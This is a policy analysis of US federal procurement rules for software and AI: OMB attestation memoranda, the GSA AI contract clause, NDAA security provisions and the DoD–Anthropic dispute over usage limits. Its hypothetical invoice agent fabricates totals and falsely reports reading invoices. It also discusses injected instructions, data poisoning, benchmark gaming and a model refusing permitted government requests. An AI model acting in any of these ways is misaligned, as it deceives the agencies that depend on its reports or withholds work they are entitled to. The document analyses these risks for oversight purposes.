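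President Trump removed nearly all of this on 6 June 2025 with Executive Order 14306. The order's text, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), struck out the clause, the checks and the published results. It kept NIST's work on the framework but deleted the instruction to OMB to make parts of the new edition compulsory. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 that December. As Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* notes, the older duty to collect written attestations remained. It lasted another seven months, during which no central body was required to check the attestations.

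### Withdrawal by memorandum

On 23 January 2026, OMB issued M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). The memo rescinded M-22-18 and its 2023 amendment but did not forbid agencies from asking for attestations.

| Subject | Under M-22-18, as amended | Under M-26-05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation form | The agency must obtain it before using covered software | The agency may ask for it |
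| SBOM | The agency may require it | The agency may require it on request, and for a cloud service it should cover the running system |
| Inventory | The agency must list the software covered by the memorandum | The agency must list all its software and hardware |
| Security standard | A common minimum for all agencies | Each agency sets its own, according to risk |
| Supplier that won't attest | A plan and an OMB extension, or the agency stops using the software | The agency decides |

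Vought also referred agencies to the SSDF and to CISA's draft on the minimum contents of an SBOM. CISA finished that document in July 2026, according to *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026). The guidance is still developing, but a supplier has to follow it only if a particular agency requires it.

M-22-18 bound agencies on the day OMB issued it, without a rulemaking or a vote in Congress. Getting signatures from suppliers took nearly two more years because CISA had to write a form and OMB had to approve it. The withdrawal needed no such preparation and took effect immediately. Most software suppliers had no contract clause that kept the underlying duties in force, whereas DoD's contractors still had one after the suspension of outside certification.

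A FAR clause would have been harder to remove than a memorandum, although agencies could still have suspended it through class deviations. A future OMB director could restore the requirement with a new memorandum as quickly as Vought ended it, because neither M-26-05 nor Executive Order 14306 repealed the part of the 2021 order that requires OMB to make agencies follow NIST's software guidance.

### Was it "unproven and burdensome"?

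Vought justified the withdrawal by writing that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and failed to address insecure hardware. The White House had used almost the same words about "accounting processes" in June 2025, but to criticize the January plan for checking attestations.

The complaint that M-22-18 neglected hardware is partly fair. The memo covered firmware and products containing software, but not the security of physical components. OMB could have fixed this by adding a hardware requirement.

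How burdensome attestation was depends on what is counted. CISA estimated that the form took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, and Nicholas Leiserson, a cyber official under President Biden, cites this as evidence that the burden was small. But the estimate leaves out the work of changing how a company writes software. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that the paperwork was substantial for companies with many products and versions. Some agencies sent further questions, and some wanted attestations for products long past the end of their support. Lipner, whose group represents software companies, did not find attestation especially burdensome. James Lewis, a former government official, thought suppliers were really worried about liability for misrepresenting their products, a concern the signature was partly meant to create.

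The critics' best argument is that a supplier could once give every agency the same statement, but now each agency may write its own. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software transparency, said the common form helped agencies without the resources to design their own approach. Even Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, who welcomed the change, urged the White House to prevent a patchwork of agency rules.

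*SBOM Regs Rolled Back* quotes another critic who found it odd that OMB called the practices unproven and then recommended the SSDF. The criticism is a little unfair, because OMB objected to the accounting process rather than the framework. Friedman called the SSDF "a solid tool" but said that NIST had not designed it for compliance or measurement.

There is almost no evidence on whether attestation changed how companies write software. OMB had planned to count the products that fell short at each agency, along with extensions and waivers, but Vought cited no such figures. The Department of Energy's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2025) confirms that at least one agency adapted the form for its own use, but this is little evidence of how its suppliers develop software. Lipner expected almost any company with a mature security program to meet the framework already. Any improvement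 would therefore have come mostly from companies with weaker programs, and nobody seems to have compared their practices before and after they signed.

OMB was right that the attestation process was unproven, but so is letting each agency design its own. The January 2025 plan would have produced some evidence, because CISA would have tested a sample of attestations and the results would have been public. The administration cancelled those tests and, seven months later, withdrew the requirement partly because the process was unproven.

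### The AI supplement with nothing to join

NIST had meanwhile extended the framework to AI. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024, SP 800-218A) added practices for companies that develop AI models or build products on them. President Biden had requested the supplement in his 2023 executive order on AI (EO 14110), which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

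The supplement adds tasks that ordinary software doesn't need. Developers should protect training data from tampering and check its integrity before using it. They should also allow only indirect access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and consider preventing all human access to them. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that training is hard to document fully, and they ask developers to record which parts of a model their secure practices don't cover.

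Under M-22-18, CISA could have added some of these tasks to the attestation form. OMB might also have tried to treat the supplement as one of the "subsequent updates" that agencies already had to follow, but that would have been hard to justify because Booth and colleagues wrote it as a companion to the existing edition. Neither happened before January 2026, and M-26-05 doesn't mention the supplement by name.

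NIST has not withdrawn SP 800-218A. Its project page still listed the document as final in April 2026, but no longer included a sentence from January 2025 linking it to Executive Order 14110. An agency can write any of the supplement's tasks into a contract, but it would have to choose the tasks itself and decide whether the model's developer or the firm selling the product must attest to each one. For the invoice agent, such a contract could help protect the model from theft and its training data from tampering. The agency would need another source for controls on the agent's work in the finance office, because SP 800-218A does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems.

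## The GSA clause on buying AI: from draft to policy in 2026

Since 19 October 2026, GSA's contracting officers have had to include an AI clause in new contracts for products such as chatbots and AI agents. Most of the clause comes from White House policy on how agencies should buy AI and little of it from NIST's technical work, whereas the software attestation form began with NIST guidance.

### The policies behind the clause

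In January 2023 NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions, namely govern, map, measure and manage. FIPS 200 had made the SP 800-53 baselines compulsory, but OMB never did the same for the framework. In March 2024 OMB wrote its own list of required practices for agencies that use AI, and only encouraged them to borrow others from the framework. That September, Young (2024) told agencies in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* to consider the risks of AI when planning a purchase.

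The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. The new one on using AI, M-25-21, applies its strictest rules to systems that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely impact, keep monitoring it and provide human oversight. An agency that buys the system needs the supplier's help to do much of this.

The companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Agencies must specify in the contract who owns the data and the results, stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and avoid depending on one supplier. They must also favour American AI. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), traces the GSA clause to this memorandum.

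A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". Its two "unbiased AI principles" require large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts, to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must get enough information from vendors to judge whether a product complies, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). They must also write the principles into new LLM contracts, add them to existing contracts where practicable before extending those contracts, and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles, according to The Government Contractor (2026), a legal journal. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

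### Three versions in seven months

GSA published its draft clause, number 552.239-7001, on 6 March, five days before that deadline. An earlier version, which GSA circulated online, dates from January (Holland & Knight, 2026). The March release came shortly after the Pentagon's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

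GSA had planned to add the clause in the next routine update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the large set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Suppliers had two weeks to comment. After they protested, GSA gave them two more weeks and took the clause out of that update.

On 17 June GSA published a much-revised draft in the Federal Register and invited comments until 3 August. It held a public listening session in July. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) reported that GSA might adopt the clause through a deviation, formal rulemaking or both.

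*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA first added the clause to its deviation memo, on 28 September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it from 19 October. They can also choose to add it to existing contracts. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 6 November as the planned date for adding it to the Multiple Award Schedule.

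### What changed between the versions

The March column below comes from the text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The other two columns rely mainly on Will and on law firms' summaries.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI supplied to the government or used to perform a contract | LLMs that process government data for a contract | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
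| Data use | No training or improving of models with government data | The same ban, with protection for suppliers' existing material | Wider protection for suppliers' own material, and a definition of sensitive usage records |
| American AI | Only US systems, with no foreign components | A preference for US systems | Rules on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and neutral | A stricter duty of neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective |
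| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks that GSA may keep secret | Still with undisclosed benchmarks | Automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Flow-down | The contractor answers for every AI provider behind the product | Duties depend on a company's role in the supply chain | Covers subcontractors that handle government data |
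| Cost of removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Open models | No separate rule | No clear exemption | Exemption from passing on foreign-control rules for some |

Most of the changes favoured suppliers, and the largest was to the clause's scope. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) pointed out that the March draft covered AI that a contractor used in its own work as well as AI it sold. A consultancy that used a chatbot to help write a report for an agency would have had to disclose it. The June draft narrowed the scope to LLMs that process government data, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) said it was still ambiguous when the clause would apply. The final clause generally applies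 only when the government is buying the AI, which would generally exclude the consultancy's chatbot.

According to Jones Walker, the June draft excluded LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors. The final version, however, expressly includes LLM-based document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature.

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* illustrates the problem with the flow-down rules in the March draft. A 200-person company that sold a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to answer for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it would have bought the model under standard online terms that it had no power to negotiate. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to revise the rules, and the chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

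GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. The contractor must still use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, but the clause now flows down only to those that handle government data. If the thirty-person firm with the invoice-reading agent sends invoices to another company's model over the internet, that company handles government data and the clause should apply to it. If the firm instead downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model's developer never receives an invoice and has no obligations to the government. This limit is sensible for protecting data, but it is less helpful if the model itself is unreliable, because the company best able to fix it may be outside the contract.

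*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, August 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to exempt developers of open-source and open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters but not its training code and data.

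GSA adopted a partial exemption. Contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign control for open-source components or fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, parameters, code and data. The exemption doesn't cover open-weight models. This distinction is defensible because an agency can look for problems in a fully open model's training data but not in an open-weight model's. The exemption may help few suppliers, though, because developers of the most capable open models seldom publish their training data.

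**Neutrality.** The March draft required commercial efforts to keep a system from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA made the duty stricter in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The Business Software Alliance asked for a duty of commercially reasonable efforts. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected to the neutrality principles.

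The final clause drops most of this language. A contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the LLM prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can still ask for documents on how the contractor tests for the unbiased AI principles, and it can test the model for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. It would also be unclear to a supplier, who could lose the use of its product over it.

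President Trump's order on woke AI required an agency to charge a supplier for removing its system if the agency ended the contract because the supplier had broken its terms. GSA could therefore limit this liability but not easily abolish it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft added a cap and a chance for the supplier to fix the problem before termination. Under the final 25 per cent cap, a supplier with a $200,000 order would owe at most $50,000 for removing the system.

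The final clause lets the government suspend an AI system at any time. Both drafts allowed suspension until the supplier had fixed the system's performance problems, which implied that there had to be some. An agency can now stop an AI agent that is behaving dangerously without first proving a breach, which is a safety benefit, but it can also stop one for a bad reason.

### The right to test a model

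The GSA clause allows an agency to run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". None of the security requirements in the earlier cases gave the government a contractual right to measure a model's truthfulness.

Under the March draft, the agency would test the system as its own staff used it, and the contractor would have to supply the necessary tools and interfaces. GSA would own the benchmarks and would not have to share them or the results with the supplier.

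The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks. The request is reasonable, because suppliers can't easily fix or dispute a failure on questions they haven't seen. But GSA has good reason to refuse, since a supplier that knew the questions could train its model to answer them and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Publishing the method and a few sample questions would meet much of the suppliers' concern without revealing the full test.

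The government has reserved the right to test for truthfulness, but this is weaker than a standard because suppliers have no published threshold for what level is acceptable. An agency without the staff or tools to run the tests may never use this right, and so far there are no public results to show how often agencies do.

### When a model update requires a notice

Suppliers have an ongoing duty to report certain changes. According to Will, a contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that does any of the following:

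- materially increases bias in the outputs
- weakens safety guardrails or limits on the model's behaviour
- makes the outputs less truthful or the system's performance worse

Suppose the invoice firm has signed a contract with this clause, and on 2 November its model supplier replaces the old version. The firm keeps 200 test invoices, 50 of which have an unreadable total. The model should flag those 50 for a person.

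| Response to the 50 unreadable totals | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the invoice for a person | 48 | 30 |
| Invents a plausible total | 2 | 20 |

The firm gets these results on 10 November. The agent now makes up 40 per cent of the totals it cannot read, up from 4 per cent, which is a material loss of truthfulness on any reasonable reading. If the seven days run from discovery, as they did in the March draft, the firm must notify the agency by 17 November. Under that draft, the notice would describe the change, its purpose, how the firm evaluated it, and the new limitations.

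The firm would also have to send a notice if the new model was more likely to obey instructions that a fraudster had hidden in an invoice, because that would weaken a guardrail. It would not have to send one if the update only made the agent cheaper to run.

The notice doesn't stop the update, so by 17 November the new model may have been drafting payment entries for fifteen days. The duty also works best with firms that test every update, since a firm that never reran its 200 invoices might not know it had anything to report. GSA partly dealt with this in March by asking suppliers to make commercial efforts to check outputs regularly against verified sources.

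Access to the new model before the switch would help more. The March draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026) confirms in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final clause still combines notice of changes with access to successor models and testing by the buyer. With such access, the finance office could have found the invented totals before they reached its payment records. The thirty-person firm can offer this access only if its own model supplier keeps the old version running.

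### What the clause requires of agents

The final clause clearly covers the invoice agent. Its scope explicitly includes an "agentic system", along with chatbots and generative assistants, if an LLM is a material feature and government data goes in or comes out.

The March draft contained a specific rule for agents, in a paragraph on human oversight. The contractor had to give the government a way to oversee the system, intervene in its work and trace what it did. If the system used "agentic processes", it had to summarize the steps between input and output, including:

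- its intermediate actions and decision points
- which model it had sent each task to, and why
- how it had retrieved information, with links and relevant excerpts

An official could have used such a summary to see that the invoice agent had opened 160 of the 200 invoices before reporting that it had finished. But the system would have written the summary itself, and an agent that falsely reports reading an invoice might repeat the claim there. A log from the invoice database would be better evidence. The draft mentioned an audit trail as one place to show the steps, but didn't require the trail to come from a source other than the AI system.

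The draft also did not limit an agent's permissions. It restricted which people could see government data and required suppliers to keep each customer's data separate. A supplier could have complied while giving an agent far more access than its task required, and the agency would have had to catch that through SP 800-53 and its own authorization process.

Will's account of the final clause mentions no duties for AI agents beyond those for other LLM products, although a news article would not cover every paragraph. Wiley reports that if compliance depends on how the agency configures and deploys the LLM, the contractor must provide the guidance, documentation and technical means to do both properly. This duty matters for AI agents because the agency often decides which systems an agent can reach.

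### A familiar title with little technical guidance

The March title, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", resembles that of a FAR clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems". The 15 safeguards in the lowest level of DoD's certification scheme come from the FAR clause. An assessor can check each safeguard separately. One, for example, limits access to authorized users and to processes acting for them.

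For security, GSA's March draft required "reasonable technical, administrative, physical, and organizational safeguards" but had no comparable list, so contractors had to work out what those safeguards were. Some of its data rules were more specific, such as a requirement to log each time a person viewed government data. In June GSA changed the title to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems (LLMs)", which describes the contents better.

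The March draft mentioned the AI Risk Management Framework once, requiring contractors to provide, on request, system documentation consistent with it, such as a system card (a developer's published account of a system's abilities and limits). Contractors did not have to carry out the framework's risk management. The draft also directed suppliers to CISA's incident reporting form and gave FedRAMP's incident procedures priority where the two conflicted.

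The final clause refers to SP 800-53, but only to help define open-source software. This is an odd use of the catalog, since its control on least privilege would suit agents well. Suppliers of cloud-based AI may still have to meet the catalog's controls through FedRAMP. GSA's clause adds contract terms on data, notice and model behaviour, but does little to turn NIST's technical advice on AI into requirements.

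### Regulating AI by contract

Critics object that GSA made policy for much of the AI industry without making a regulation. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) made this objection to the March draft, which GSA had issued as part of a contract update instead of through notice-and-comment rulemaking. GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, which Alston & Bird say include the Schedule program and OASIS+, a large set of contracts for professional services. A supplier that refused the terms might lose access to most of its federal customers.

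The objection is weaker for the later versions. Suppliers had 47 days to comment on the June draft, more than the usual statutory minimum of 30, and the final clause took effect 124 days after GSA published that draft, more than the usual minimum of 60. Suppliers also plainly influenced the result. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported in July that contractors already considered the clause better than before, and GSA then changed it again.

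But some of the final terms, such as suspension at any time, were not in the draft that suppliers saw, so they had no chance to comment on them. GSA has not treated the summer's comments as a substitute for the formal rulemaking that Koses promised. It has given no dates for that rulemaking, so suppliers could work under the current text for years.

A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and that the revisions had clarified contractors' obligations and made the clause more commercially workable. The record of changes supports that. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, did not comment on the final version. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

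Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when most of the neutrality language was removed. She considers the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", but noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order remained in force. Her criticism is sharper than the one about procedure, because more public comment would not have let GSA drop a duty that the President had imposed on every agency.

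Tillipman also improved the text. At the July session she proposed three questions for deciding whether a record of AI use deserves protection: is it tied to government use, does it reveal how the government operates, and could someone work that out by combining several records? GSA's definition of "government usage context" closely resembles her test. For example, a log showing that the finance office sent the invoice agent four times its usual workload in one week might be harmless alone, but combined with other logs it could reveal an unannounced purchase. She was pleased with the definition, though she thought GSA still had "a lot of work to do" on protecting data without making products worse or driving suppliers away.

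Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said that even the milder language on objectivity leaves some room for an official to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though less than the earlier drafts did. The March draft would have given officials a more direct way to do this by barring an AI system from refusing a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies" and letting the government use the system for any lawful purpose. The same draft required suppliers to report any weakening of guardrails, so a supplier could have had to remove a safeguard for the government and then notify the government of the removal. Crowell & Moring report that GSA pulled back the broad right of use in June.

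The clause also covers only companies that sell to the government, and only the products they sell to it. If the invoice firm sells the same agent to a hospital, the clause does not require it to tell the hospital when the model starts producing false totals. The clause does not cover the government's conduct as a buyer either. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

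Private buyers can copy the clause's terms. Zava recommends that they ask for the same combination of notice, access to the new model and their own tests when they renew a contract, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. If enough customers did this, suppliers might find it easier to offer everyone the same terms, though one blogger's advice doesn't show that this has begun.

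## Defence contracts for AI: a security framework ordered by Congress and a dispute over usage limits

DoD sets its own terms for buying AI, and in the winter of 2025–26 it received two instructions about what to require of suppliers. In December, Congress ordered it to make them protect AI systems from theft and tampering, but set no deadline for these requirements. About three weeks later, Pete Hegseth, its secretary, told the department to write a right to "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Within two months, his demand led DoD to exclude Anthropic, a leading AI company.

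### What Congress ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, requires DoD to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires. It must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow those practices. A class deviation might well count as similar action.

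The duty would fall on any organization that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract or other agreement with DoD. The thirty-person firm from the earlier examples would have to comply if it sold its invoice-reading agent to a DoD finance office. But the company that trained the underlying model might have no agreement with DoD, in which case DoD would need a flow-down paragraph to extend the duty to that company.

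SP 800-171 protects government information on a contractor's computers. Section 1513 also covers an AI system's source code, model weights and training data, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. Much of this belongs to the supplier. The table lists the main threats Congress named, with invented examples.

| Threat | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Insiders | An engineer copies the model's weights to a personal drive |
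| Data poisoning | Someone plants false training examples so that the model accepts a fraudster's invoices |
| Counterfeit parts | A server contains a fake component with a hidden function |
| Tampering | An intruder changes the agent's instructions after the agency has tested it |
| Exposure or theft | A badly configured storage account makes the invoices public |

The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. All of these requirements extend conventional security to new kinds of property, and none would detect an agent that invents totals for unreadable invoices.

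DoD must scale the requirements to the harm that theft or tampering would do, and give priority to the most capable systems. The strictest level would require protection similar to that of national security systems, and probably only the few developers of the most powerful models would have to meet it. Congress also told DoD to tailor the rules narrowly to each supplier's work, which should spare the invoice firm the heaviest costs.

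### NIST, CMMC and the cost test

In Section 1513, Congress told DoD to draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible. That series includes SP 800-218A, the supplement on secure AI development. The supplement lost its most likely route into contracts when OMB withdrew software attestation, but Congress's instruction gives DoD a reason to adopt the supplement's advice on protecting training data and model weights.

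As far as feasible, DoD must also build the framework as an extension of its existing ones, including CMMC. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* concluded that DoD was unlikely to abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI. DoD then suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July 2026.

The suspension doesn't cancel Section 1513, because a department cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. DoD could add AI requirements to the self-assessments that remain, or decide that extending CMMC is not feasible and base the framework on something else. If it chose self-assessment, developers would grade how well they protect their own model weights, and DoD could get false scores, as it did from MORSECORP.

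Section 1513 also requires the secretary to consider the costs and benefits of any requirements to DoD, national security and American technological leadership before imposing them. In particular, the secretary must weigh slower AI development against reduced security risks. Congress set no threshold for this test, so DoD has a lot of discretion. It could cite cost to keep the AI rules light, as it did when it suspended the CMMC assessments. But DoD could use the same test to justify strict rules, since a foreign government that stole a leading model would also damage American technological leadership.

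Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that neither the framework nor the contract requirements have a deadline. DoD has to write a plan with milestones, and it owed the congressional defence committees a status update by 16 June 2026. The law doesn't require DoD to publish the update, and it is unclear whether DoD delivered it or has drafted a rule. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC also began with a provision in an annual defence act and took years to reach contracts.

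### The neighbouring provisions

Two other sections of the act cover how DoD governs and evaluates AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all AI that DoD uses. The policy must address risks such as data poisoning, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

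Section 1533 deals more directly with how the models behave. It creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and checks against DoD's ethical principles for AI. A performance standard could cover the invented invoice totals, but suppliers would not have to meet it until DoD applied it in a contract or made it a condition of buying.

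Congress may add to these provisions in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed the bill, but the Senate version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). At that stage, none of the bill's provisions, including any on AI agents, bound DoD or its suppliers.

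### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how much they trusted the company at first. DoD gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 DoD and GSA authorized Claude through FedRAMP for the most sensitive unclassified work. A month later DoD signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

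Anthropic's usage policy for DoD was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how DoD used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and DoD asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 then made a similar term compulsory in all of DoD's contracts for AI services. The dates below come from the district court, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels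 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
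| 5 March | DoD's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds DoD's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |
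| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 20 November | The request is still pending |

At the February meeting Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That threat is hard to reconcile with the designation, because it implied that Claude was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Negotiations continued after the designation, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the DoD under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

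### The case for "any lawful use"

DoD mainly argues that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. According to MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Hegseth told Anthropic that DoD's other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

DoD also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesperson Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the law already sets the necessary limits and a supplier should not add its own.

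Michael gave more practical reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told DoD it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, DoD had a serious objection, because a commander under fire can't wait for a supplier's permission.

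The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that the military faces an operational risk when a supplier can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology, even if the supplier intends no sabotage. It does not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. The institute filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

### The case for the limits

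Anthropic presented its limit on lethal autonomous warfare as a judgment about reliability. It believed, based on its own training and testing, that Claude could not yet do such work dependably, and a mistake could kill people. Amodei wrote to DoD that the proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He also offered repeatedly to help DoD move to another supplier.

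Anthropic defended its surveillance limit partly by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, if an agency lawfully acquired millions of separate records about where people go, a model could combine them into a profile of each person, which would once have required an enormous staff. If combining the records is lawful, "any lawful use" permits it, but Anthropic's limit might not.

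The two positions conflict here because Parnell's assurance settles the matter only if everything Anthropic would call mass surveillance is already illegal, and Anthropic argues that some of it may be legal. Congress could resolve this by changing the law. A supplier's contract is a weak substitute for legislation because it covers only one company's product and the supplier may never learn of a breach.

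### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed his decisions. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco reviewed the designation under a defence procurement law that lets DoD exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond and acted arbitrarily.

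Lin relied heavily on what the government had conceded. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer argued that Anthropic could access and change a deployed model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin emphasized that DoD was free to choose another AI supplier, but she objected to the much broader penalties, including the order that stopped contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic.

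The Washington appeals court upheld the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for DoD's view that Claude posed a risk the law covers. The majority said DoD had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes a passage in which the judges also took seriously the risk that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

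The two courts applied different laws and also interpreted the same events differently. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such episode in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

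Military buyers have good reason to worry about refusals, but an "any lawful use" clause does little to prevent them, because removing a restriction from a contract doesn't retrain the model. DoD could learn more about refusals by testing, and according to Lin's order, DoD and cloud providers already test each new Claude model before operational use. But testing can't cover every situation, so DoD will always depend to some extent on the company that trained the model.

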